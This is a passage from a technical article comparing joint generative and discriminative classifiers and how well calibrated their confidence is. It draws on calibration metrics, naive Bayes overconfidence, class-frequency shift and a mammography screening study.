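# Joint Generative Models of Labels and Features, and the Calibration of Their Uncertainty

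## What is a joint model of labels and features, and when is its confidence calibrated?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, and people or other programs act on these probabilities. In German breast cancer screening, for example, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023 they could choose to use software that sorts the examinations beforehand. The software tags an examination as "normal" when its score is very low, and raises an alert when a radiologist judges an examination with a very high score to be unsuspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports that 56.7% of 461,818 examinations were tagged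 "normal". Radiologists who saw the tags spent 43% less time on those examinations than on the others. Screening still found 45 cancers among the examinations tagged "normal".

The radiologist sees a tag but not the probability it is based on. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective analysis of the same approach, uses two thresholds on the system's confidence to determine which examinations count as clear and which go to a radiologist as uncertain. If the software estimates a 0.1% chance of cancer when the true figure is 1%, a quick reading is a mistake, and the radiologist can't tell that from the screen.

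A classifier usually models only the probability of the label given the input. A *joint model* assigns a likelihood to the input and the label together, so it also estimates how common such an input is. Researchers have long expected joint models to give more trustworthy confidence than ordinary classifiers and to perform better when the data change.

### Two ways to factor one distribution

Write x for the input (the "features") and y for its label. Any joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

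p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The product p(y) p(x | y) describes picking a class according to its frequency and then an input typical of that class, while p(x) p(y | x) describes picking an input and then its label. The term p(x) is the density of the input, which measures how much probability the model places around x, whatever its label.

A *discriminative classifier* models only p(y | x). It is usually a neural network that computes one number per class, called a logit, followed by a softmax. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so that the outputs add up to one. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the labelled examples.

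A *generative classifier* learns a separate density p(x | y) for each class, along with the class frequencies p(y). With K classes, Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = p(x | y = k) p(y = k) / [ p(x | y = 1) p(y = 1) + … + p(x | y = K) p(y = K) ]

Suppose that a certain pattern in a mammogram is 50 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. This factor is invented, but we can take the frequency of cancer from a real study. Among women who had attended screening before, Eisemann and colleagues estimated 6.2 detected cancers per 1,000 in the group with software support. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a woman with the pattern has cancer is then 50 × 0.0062 / (50 × 0.0062 + 0.9938), or about 24%.

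A *hybrid model* takes the other factorisation and trains both of its parts at once, with parameters that the parts share. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, maximise the sum over the training examples of

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

where λ is the *generative weight*. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary joint log-likelihood. At λ = 0 only the discriminative part is left. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their model performed better with a scaling factor on log p(x), because x and y differ so much in size: a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers and its label is one, so the term for the image can easily swamp the term for the label.

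The distinction between generative and discriminative models is less sharp than their names suggest. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, showed that a discriminative classifier is a joint model in which p(y | x) and p(x) have entirely separate parameters. Fitting p(x) then has no effect on the label probabilities, so it can be left out. Constraining the two sets of parameters to be equal gives the generative classifier. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, used a prior that pulls the two sets towards each other without making them equal. On an artificial two-class problem with 200 training points per class, only two of them labelled, accuracy was highest when the pull was of intermediate strength. That experiment measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model's confidence was calibrated.

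Class densities and class frequencies determine p(y | x), but p(y | x) and class frequencies determine only the ratios between the class densities at a given x. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats the generative and discriminative descriptions as equivalent once the class frequencies are known, which is true only up to those ratios. For example, an input that is ten times as probable under "cat" as under "dog" can have the same p(y | x) as an ordinary cat, even if it is extremely improbable under both classes. A joint model adds the density p(x), and any advantage in its confidence has to come either from p(x) or from the effect that learning p(x) has on the rest of the model.

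### What calibration is, and how to measure it

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the predictions that a calibrated classifier makes at 80%, 80% are correct. For a yes-or-no label Y, coded as 1 or 0, and a classifier f, the condition is

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

A binary classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same output, the share of positives equals that output. With many classes, the same condition can be applied to the whole list of probabilities, but checking it takes far more data than anyone has. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) explains that most work therefore checks only the probability of the predicted class, which is what "confidence" normally means.

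The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.80, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. If 26 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE does not show the direction of either error.

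A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. In the German study, screening found cancer in about 6.2 of every 1,000 women. A program that ignored the images and gave every woman a 0.62% chance of such a cancer would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.62% of them had one, but it would not help a radiologist. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this kind of classifier to make the general point that calibration compares the label only with the classifier's output, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the input.

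*Proper scoring rules* cover both aspects. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. One standard rule, the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), is the average of −log p(y | x) at the true label, which cross-entropy training minimises. The other, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the list of class probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere; some authors also divide by the number of classes. The NLL becomes infinite if a classifier gives the true class a probability of zero even once, while the Brier score is bounded and so penalises extreme mistakes less.

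Both scores split into a part for miscalibration and a part for how well the outputs separate the cases. In the example above, if we score only the event "this prediction is right", the squared error between the confidence and the outcome averages 0.194 over the 100 predictions. Correcting the confidences from 0.9 to 0.80 and from 0.6 to 0.65 lowers the score to 0.187, so miscalibration accounted for 0.007 of the loss. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.74, the overall accuracy, also brings the ECE to zero. But the score is then 0.192, worse than the corrected classifier's, because the confidences no longer separate the predictions that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

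Chidambaram and Ge tried this trick on a vision transformer, a widely used image classifier, using 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They gave every prediction the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on 10,000 other photographs, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%.

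| Version of the classifier | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0942 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling, a one-number correction of the logits | 0.0259 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| One constant confidence | 0.0018 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant is clearly better on ECE and accuracy, but the NLL more than doubles. Many well-known papers on calibration nevertheless feature only ECE and accuracy, and Chidambaram and Ge ask that new work always include a proper score. Ferrer and Ramos go further and would drop calibration measures from evaluation, keeping them only as a diagnostic for developers, since a slightly miscalibrated classifier that separates the classes well is more useful than a calibrated one that does not. That is right for choosing a classifier to deploy, but too strict for studying how modelling the inputs affects confidence. Such a study needs a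 calibration measure as well as NLL, because an improvement in NLL may come entirely from better separation of the classes.

ECE also has to be estimated from a finite sample, and the estimate is positive even when the true error is zero. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, their accuracy will differ from 0.90 by about 0.024 on average, by chance alone. Because ECE takes absolute values, these differences don't cancel across bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers on tabular data, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that the true calibration error was known. The median true error was only 0.012. Most of the estimators that use the same data points both to fit the accuracy curve and to measure the gap were too high in 69 to 98% of the draws. The paper proposes fitting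 a correction on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. On average, this improvement cannot exceed the true error. For two classes, though, plain ECE with equally filled bins did about as well as the paper's default method.

Binning can also understate calibration error, because opposite errors inside one bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If all 100 predictions of the worked example go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops from 0.08 to 0.04 with no change to the classifier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) points out that binned ECE can even be zero for a miscalibrated classifier. It also restates a result that, without assumptions about how smoothly the true frequencies vary with the output, no estimator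 of the (squared) calibration error is accurate for every distribution, however large the sample. The paper's own estimator sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours, so that errors in a consistent direction add up and random ones average out. Its expected value never exceeds the true error, but can fall far below it if the true frequencies change abruptly with the output. On a test set of a few thousand inputs, a difference of half a percentage point in ECE between two classifiers is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

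A joint model is calibrated if its p(x, y) equals the true distribution, because Bayes' rule then gives the true p(y | x), which is always calibrated. For example, among inputs whose true chance of being a cat is 80%, 80% are cats. Ferrer and Ramos point out that every classifier is also perfectly calibrated against its own model of the data. A generative classifier can produce such data by drawing a class and then an input from that class, and its confidence on those samples would be exactly right, however poor the model. Calibration is always relative to some distribution, and the relevant one is the distribution of the data the classifier will be used on.

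### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of change

A confidence of 50% can mean different things. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary (it means "head"), while nothing can tell them in advance how the coin will land.

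*Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even with full knowledge of the data distribution, because the classes overlap. For example, some mammograms look the same whether or not there is a cancer. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the model itself, which more data would reduce. The division depends on what counts as the input. *JUCAL* (2026) and Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that an extra measurement can separate overlapping classes. German radiologists take such a measurement when they recall a woman for an ultrasound.

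When several people have labelled the same picture, we can test how well a classifier captures overlap. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) did this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with the spread of labels people gave each one. It tested hybrids built on energy-based models, which give each input an unnormalised score instead of a density. The hybrids matched the human spread most closely at an intermediate mix of generative and discriminative training. Purely discriminative models correctly predicted the most popular label but understated the disagreement. This is encouraging for joint models, though matching human doubt about blurry pictures is only one part of calibration.

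Epistemic uncertainty is harder to define. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers use the term for different quantities: some compute it from the variance of predictions, some from the information that a new label would give about the model's parameters, and some from the density of the input. The density-based definition can make joint models seem attractive because they include p(x). But a low p(x) means that an input is rare, and a rare input can still be easy to label, such as a photo of a cat against a bright purple wall.

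An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, such as a chest X-ray given to a mammography classifier. To handle such inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues have a hybrid model reject any input whose density p(x) falls below a threshold set slightly under the lowest density in the training set. The system then uses class probabilities that don't depend on the input, such as equal probabilities for every class.

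*Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the training data and the data in use. It has three kinds, defined by the factors of p(x, y).

- The inputs change: p(x) differs while p(y | x) stays the same. A clinic starts to screen an older group of women, and a given image still means what it meant before.
- The class frequencies change: p(y) differs while p(x | y) stays the same. Cancer becomes more common, but cancers look as they always did.
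- The link between input and label changes: p(y | x) itself differs. A new guideline redraws the line between benign and malignant, and the same image now gets another label.

Real shifts mix these three types, of which a change in class frequencies is the simplest to correct. For two classes, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) moves the threshold for predicting "positive" from 0.5 to r/(r + r′), where r is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and r′ is the ratio in use. A classifier trained on equal numbers and used where there is one positive for every nine negatives should therefore predict "positive" only above 0.9. The rule requires that the classifier's outputs were calibrated before the shift and that the new ratio is known. A generative classifier can make the same correction by replacing p(y) in Bayes' rule with the new class frequencies.

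### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Three claims about joint models are easy to conflate. The first is that the label probabilities p(y | x) are calibrated on new inputs from the same source as the training set, which can be tested with ECE and a proper score together. The second is that the density p(x) flags unfamiliar inputs, which can be tested by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the unfamiliar ones get lower densities. The third is that accuracy and calibration hold up under shift, which can only be tested by measuring both again on the shifted data.

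None of these implies the others. Minka's construction shows this for density and calibration. With separate parameters for p(x) and p(y | x), a model could have a perfect p(x) and a badly overconfident p(y | x), and improving the density would not change the label probabilities. Conversely, a discriminative classifier with exactly the right p(y | x) for mammograms has no density that could be used to reject the chest X-ray.

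Shift can make a model miscalibrated even if it passes both of the other tests. Eisemann and colleagues estimated 9.3 detected cancers per 1,000 women at their first screening, compared with the 6.2 per 1,000 at later rounds used in the Bayes' rule example. A generative classifier that is perfect for the later rounds might be used on women at their first screening. If cancers look the same in both groups, and so does healthy tissue, each mammogram is of a familiar kind and its density under the model won't reveal the shift. For the pattern that is 50 times as common with cancer as without, the classifier still gives a 24% probability of cancer, but the correct probability is now 32%.

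## Why might modelling the inputs improve a classifier's confidence?

A generative classifier has to learn what each class looks like before it can tell the classes apart, which is harder than classification alone. Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. Ng and Jordan quoted this advice in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), then showed that solving the more general problem can help. A joint model may need fewer labelled examples. It can also learn from unlabelled inputs, and it stores the class frequencies separately, so a user can replace them. Each advantage depends on a condition, and most of the evidence concerns accuracy, not confidence.

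A small example helps with all of them. Suppose that a single measurement x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of two classes, with mean −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class: N(−1, 1) and N(+1, 1). If π is the frequency of the positive class, Bayes' rule gives

log [ p(+ | x) / p(− | x) ] = 2x + log [ π / (1 − π) ]

because the squared terms of the two densities cancel. The left side is the log-odds of the positive class, and the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)) turns it into a probability. With equally frequent classes and x = 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73.

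Logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, assumes this straight-line form and fits the slope and intercept directly to the labels. Its generative counterpart, linear discriminant analysis, estimates the two means, the shared variance and the class frequencies, then computes the slope and intercept from them. With unlimited data both methods reach a slope of 2, so they can differ only in how quickly their estimates approach it as the data grow.

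### Fewer labelled examples

In 1975 Bradley Efron calculated how many training examples the generative approach saves when the classes are normal with equal variances. Lee and Wang explain his method and reprint his figures in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*. Because the classes overlap, no classifier can get below a certain error rate. The error rate of a classifier fitted to n examples exceeds this minimum by an amount proportional to 1/n. Efron measured the efficiency of logistic regression by dividing the excess for discriminant analysis by the excess for logistic regression. An efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples as discriminant analysis to reach the same error rate.

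| Distance between class means (standard deviations) | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples it needs for every 100 that discriminant analysis needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

Discriminant analysis has a large advantage over logistic regression only when the classes are far apart, where both methods make few mistakes anyway. In the two-class example, the distance between the classes is 2. By Efron's formula, the error rate with 100 training examples is about 0.24 percentage points above the minimum for discriminant analysis and about 0.27 points above it for logistic regression.

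These figures measure errors, which in this example depend only on where the classifier puts the boundary between the classes. Confidence also depends on the slope. With 100 examples and a true slope of 2, the same large-sample theory gives the slope estimate a standard error of about 0.35 under discriminant analysis and 0.39 under logistic regression. Logistic regression therefore needs about 25% more examples to estimate the slope equally well, and 11% more for the boundary. Modelling the inputs helps confidence more than accuracy here, but neither gain is large.

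Ng and Jordan found a much larger gap in problems with many features. Their generative classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, and their discriminative classifier was again logistic regression. With d features, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to get close to its own final error can grow as slowly as log d, while the number for logistic regression grows in proportion to d. At these rates, going from a thousand features to a million doubles the number of examples naive Bayes needs and multiplies the number for logistic regression by a thousand.

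The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, as a simple frequency or average. The chance that one such estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples are enough to keep the estimates accurate for many more features. Efron's version of discriminant analysis needs more examples because it also estimates how every pair of features varies together, which takes at least about as many examples as there are features.

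With unlimited data, however, naive Bayes usually has a higher error than logistic regression. Both methods draw a linear boundary, and with that much data logistic regression (in the version Ng and Jordan analysed) finds the best one. Ng and Jordan therefore predicted that naive Bayes would do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. They tested this on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and mostly saw the predicted pattern. In a few cases, mainly very small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

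The proof assumes that a constant fraction of the features carry information about the class. The log-odds, which add up one term per feature, are then rarely near zero, so small errors in the terms don't change the decision. But the same condition can make naive Bayes overconfident. If 200 features each add 0.1 to the log-odds on average, the total is 20, and naive Bayes reports a confidence of 99.9999998% for a typical input. That is fine if the features really are independent within each class, because mistakes are then very rare too. If many of them measure the same thing, naive Bayes counts the same evidence many times, and its confidence is far too high. The theorem shows only that naive Bayes quickly reaches its final error rate, and the final classifier may be badly calibrated.

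*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to deep learning. It generalises the proof to more than two classes and to logistic regression trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy. Ng and Jordan had assumed that logistic regression minimises the number of training errors. For a fixed number of classes, the growth rates are still log d for naive Bayes and d for logistic regression. The proof for logistic regression also assumes that a linear classifier can come close to the best possible log loss, which is plausible for features from a good pre-trained network but hard to check.

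They then fitted both classifiers to features from seven frozen, pretrained image networks. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its final error sooner in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but it beat logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of them, mostly with networks that had learned from images paired with labels or captions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such networks separate the classes more clearly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the vision transformer had the second-smallest separation of the seven and still showed both regimes.

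Zheng and colleagues, like Ng and Jordan, measured error rather than confidence. The argument that small samples favour the confidence of a joint model therefore rests on settings like Efron's, where the model of the inputs is exactly right. If that model is misspecified, the advantage can reverse.

### Inputs without labels

Only a small fraction of hospital scans have a confirmed diagnosis, so a classifier that could also learn from the unlabelled ones would have an advantage. Minka calls the parameters of p(y | x) θ and those of p(x) θ′. An unlabelled input contributes only the factor p(x | θ′) to the likelihood, so it changes the label probabilities only if θ′ is tied to θ, as in a generative classifier.

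If the class means in the two-class example were −3 and +3, the unlabelled inputs would form two clusters. A generative classifier could find the centre of each, and one labelled example per class would normally be enough to tell which cluster is which. With means of −1 and +1, the two bell curves overlap so much that their sum has a single flat-topped peak. The classifier can then estimate the means from unlabelled inputs only by using the exact shape of that peak, so it depends heavily on the assumption that each class is normal.

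Researchers had noticed that generative models often classify better when fitted to p(y | x) alone, a practice known as "discriminative training". Minka objects to the name because a given model has only one likelihood, so fitting p(y | x) alone is the ordinary way to train a different model, in which θ and θ′ are free to differ. This freedom reduces bias but leaves more uncertainty about the parameters. Bishop and Lasserre reason that if the generative model described the data perfectly, the extra freedom would only make the results poorer, so when the discriminative version does better, the model of the inputs must be wrong.

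If the model is partly wrong and labels are scarce, a compromise makes sense. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that performance was then best somewhere between the two extremes. Bishop and Lasserre write the prior that pulls the two sets of parameters together as

p(θ, θ′) ∝ p(θ) p(θ′) (1/σ) exp( −‖θ − θ′‖² / 2σ² )

The model is generative when σ is near zero and discriminative when σ is very large. At values in between, unlabelled inputs influence the estimate of θ′, which in turn influences the estimate of θ.

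Bishop and Lasserre's artificial problem shows why an intermediate link can be more accurate than either extreme. They drew the data from two elongated ovals, labelled only two points per class, and allowed the model only circles. The purely generative version fitted its circles to all 400 points and put the boundary at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative version used only the four labelled points and missed the elongation. They also tried the method on photographs of eight kinds of object, such as cows, faces and motorbikes, with 5 labelled and 45 unlabelled training images per class. An intermediate link was again the most accurate.

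The hybrid objective of Nalisnick and colleagues, log p(y | x) + λ log p(x), mixes the extremes in another way. Several researchers had already maximised a weighted average of the two log-likelihoods, with weight α on log p(y | x) and 1 − α on log p(x, y). Since log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x), this average equals log p(y | x) + (1 − α) log p(x), which is the hybrid objective with λ = 1 − α. Bishop and Lasserre object that it doesn't come from the likelihood of a well-defined model, so a user has to choose λ by trial on held-out data. In their own model, Bayesian methods could in principle choose σ from the training data alone, though they left that for later work. Their model also has twice as many parameters as the original.

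This argument for joint models has two good replies. First, with plenty of labels, a discriminative classifier has little need for the extra inputs. Second, if the model of the inputs is poor, one can improve it instead of loosening its link to the labels, as the statistician Herbert Lee suggested in the published discussion of Bishop and Lasserre's paper. Deep generative models take this approach.

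The image experiments again measured only accuracy, but a toy problem provides some evidence on uncertainty. In *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of Uncertainty Quantification*, Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024) fitted a straight line with noise to a few labelled points, whose labels were numbers rather than classes. Adding unlabelled points brought the generative model's predicted distribution closer to the true one, which they knew because they had designed the problem. The discriminative model's predictions with and without the extra points did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The conditions were favourable because the models could represent the true relation.

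### Class frequencies that a user can replace

Suppose the positive class in the two-class example falls to 10% of cases. At x = 0.5 the measurement still contributes 1 to the log-odds, but the class frequencies now contribute log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The total is −1.20, so the probability of the positive class drops from 0.73 to 0.23. Someone with a generative classifier only has to change π to make this correction.

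Argouarc'h and colleagues examine this for Bayesian classifiers, which don't commit to one setting of their parameters. They average over all settings, weighting each by how plausible the training data make it. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*. For a training set D, a new input x and its unknown label y, it takes these forms:

generative: p(y | x, D) ∝ π(y) ∫ p(x | y, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

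discriminative: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The generative formula includes the class frequencies π(y) as a separate term, whereas a discriminative classifier absorbs them from its training set along with everything else. If the training set contains equal numbers of both classes, the classifier converges to 0.73 at x = 0.5, however much similar data it trains on. That is too high if positives make up only 10% of the cases in use.

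To test this, Argouarc'h and colleagues used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing. The discriminative model was an ordinary network with four hidden layers. The generative model had a similar number of parameters and used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose densities can be computed exactly. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

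| Training set | MNIST, discriminative | MNIST, generative | FashionMNIST, discriminative | FashionMNIST, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class frequencies as the test set | 96.3% | 97.5% | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| Different class frequencies | 95.2% | 97.7% | 70.0% | 84.8% |
| Same frequencies, few labelled examples | 93.5% | 96.9% | 76.2% | 83.7% |

The comparison behind the 15-point gap on FashionMNIST favoured the generative model. That model received the class frequencies of the test set, while the discriminative model was not corrected for them. The generative model also learned from the test inputs as unlabelled data, which probably explains much of its lead when labels were few.

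Correcting the discriminative model would have been easy. If its outputs are right for the old class frequencies, one multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × π_new(y) / π_old(y)

At x = 0.5 the old odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or 2.72. The correction divides them by 9, which gives 0.30 and a probability of 0.23, as before. If the new class frequencies are unknown, a procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002 estimates them from unlabelled inputs. It corrects the probabilities using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. So a discriminative classifier can make some use of unlabelled inputs.

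The correction works because p(y | x) already contains the ratio between the class densities. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* shows how to recover this ratio even from a classifier that outputs only decisions. The method varies the frequency of the positive class and finds where the best decision for a given x changes. In the example, the decision at x = 0.5 switches from positive to negative when the frequency falls below 0.27. The two classes are equally likely at that point, so the positive density is 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7 times the negative one. The paper calls the distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers "superficial" for this reason. However, its analysis mostly assumes unlimited data, while the differences described so far largely concern limited data.

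If an overconfident network outputs 0.95 at x = 0.5 instead of 0.73, however, the corrected probability is 0.68 instead of 0.23. Inaccurate class densities cause the same kind of error in a generative classifier. Keeping the class frequencies separate makes the correction convenient, but it doesn't give a generative classifier better confidence estimates than a calibrated discriminative classifier whose user knows the old and new frequencies.

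Argouarc'h and colleagues claim a similar benefit when there are several measurements of the same case. In the balanced example, two independent readings of 0.5 together give log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88, which a generative classifier gets by multiplying the densities of the readings. A discriminative classifier can also get 0.88, by multiplying the odds from the two readings and dividing once by the odds of the classes in the training set. Argouarc'h and colleagues argue that it can't combine readings, because it would need the class frequencies that its own outputs imply, which nobody can compute exactly, but the training frequencies are a reasonable substitute.

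### Confidence far from the data

A joint model isn't necessarily less confident about inputs unlike its training data, although many people expect it to be because it can assign them a low density. In the two-class example with equally frequent classes, the density p(x) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10, compared with 0.24 at x = 0. Yet the log-odds at x = 10 are 20, so the classifier's confidence in the positive class is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. The label probability depends only on the ratio of the class densities, which gives the same logistic function that a discriminative classifier would fit, and its confidence keeps rising as x moves away from the data. A user could still treat the low density as a separate warning signal.

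Averaging over parameters changes this, and here a generative classifier does have something extra. In the discriminative case, Argouarc'h and colleagues show, a new input without its label says nothing about the parameters. In the generative case it does, because parameter settings that make the input likely become more plausible:

p(θ | x, D) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ | D)

Suppose that the training set has ten examples of each class, with sample means of −1 and +1 and a pooled variance of 1, and that the classifier starts with no preference among means and variances. A measurement of 10 is almost impossible if the true variance is 1, so it shifts belief towards larger variances. With a larger variance, 10 is less extreme and is weaker evidence of its class. Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a confidence of 96% at x = 10 and 59% at x = 100, and further out the confidence returns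 to 50%. Bayesian averaging also lowers a logistic regression's confidence, but far from the data that confidence levels off at the probability that the slope is positive, which can stay close to 100%.

This average has no exact formula for networks. Argouarc'h and colleagues approximate it by alternately drawing a provisional label for the new input and drawing new parameters as if that label were part of the training set. They used ten rounds, which takes much more computation than running a trained network once. A joint network with a single setting of its parameters avoids this extra computation, but like the fixed model at x = 10, it can assign almost all the probability to one label even when the input is practically impossible under the model.

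## What happens to confidence when the model of the inputs is wrong?

The two-class example used the true class densities. Nobody knows the true densities for photographs or patient records, so real models of them are *misspecified*, meaning no setting of their parameters reproduces the true distribution. A generative classifier then applies Bayes' rule to the wrong densities, and its confidence is usually too high.

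### Evidence counted more than once

Suppose two classes are equally frequent and a feature is twice as common in the positive class as in the negative class. An input with this feature is positive with probability 2/3, or 0.67. Now suppose the dataset contains the same feature ten times under different names. The copies add no information, so the correct probability is still 0.67. But naive Bayes treats the ten columns as independent within each class, so it multiplies ten factors of 2 and estimates odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 0.999.

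Exact copies are rare, but features that describe the same object tend to agree, which has a weaker version of the same effect. In text, each additional word acts as another partial copy. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, gave evidence that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, although new words don't always add information. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) notes that logistic regression can represent the same log-odds as naive Bayes. Logistic regression avoids the problem because it fits all its weights to the labels together, so ten copies of a feature share the weight that one would get alone.

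The decision in this example is still correct, since 0.67 and 0.999 both favour the positive class. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, showed how often this happens. In their illustration, attribute B is a copy of attribute A, and a third attribute C is independent of A. Let p be the probability of the positive class given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. With equally frequent classes, the correct rule predicts "positive" when

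q > 1 − p

while naive Bayes, which counts A twice, predicts "positive" when

q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The two rules disagree on only about 10% of the possible pairs of p and q. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.35, for example, the true probability is 0.45 and naive Bayes gives 0.55. For the other pairs, naive Bayes makes the right decision even if its probability is far off, as when the true probability is 0.51 and its estimate is 0.99.

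Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods on 28 public datasets. It had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, against 77.2% for a standard decision tree. The amount of dependence between attributes barely predicted which datasets it would do better on than the other methods. Accuracy is therefore a poor check on confidence. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier that puts all its probability on the most likely class has the best possible accuracy but can have arbitrarily bad calibration.

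Bad probabilities lead to bad decisions when the stakes differ from case to case. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) studied a charity's mailings to past donors. Each letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to someone only if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeds that amount. About 5% of the people donated. The table gives results for 96,367 people who were not in the training data.

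| Probability of a donation | Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.1011 | $9,531 |
| 100% for everyone, so everyone gets a letter | 1.8989 | $10,560 |
| The average donation rate for everyone | 0.0960 | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes after correction | 0.0953 | $14,642 |

The charity would have earned more by writing to everyone than by trusting naive Bayes. But naive Bayes ranked the donors well, so Zadrozny and Elkan could use a simple correction. They sorted the training examples by score into ten equal bins and replaced each score with the share of actual donors in its bin. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, a 2005 comparison of learning methods, also found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, while the neural networks of that time were well calibrated.

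Practitioners still add a correction. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) passes the outputs of naive Bayes through a curve with three fitted parameters. Such a curve can undo the ten copies exactly by dividing the log-odds by ten, but it can't recover the true probabilities if some features have more copies than others. Suppose a second feature, which appears only once, favours the negative class 4 to 1. The true odds for an input with both features are then 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33, but naive Bayes gives 1,024 to 4, or 0.996. Dividing the log-odds by ten still gives 0.64. Correcting the final score can restore calibration on average, but it can't adjust each feature's contribution separately.

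### A label is a tiny part of an image

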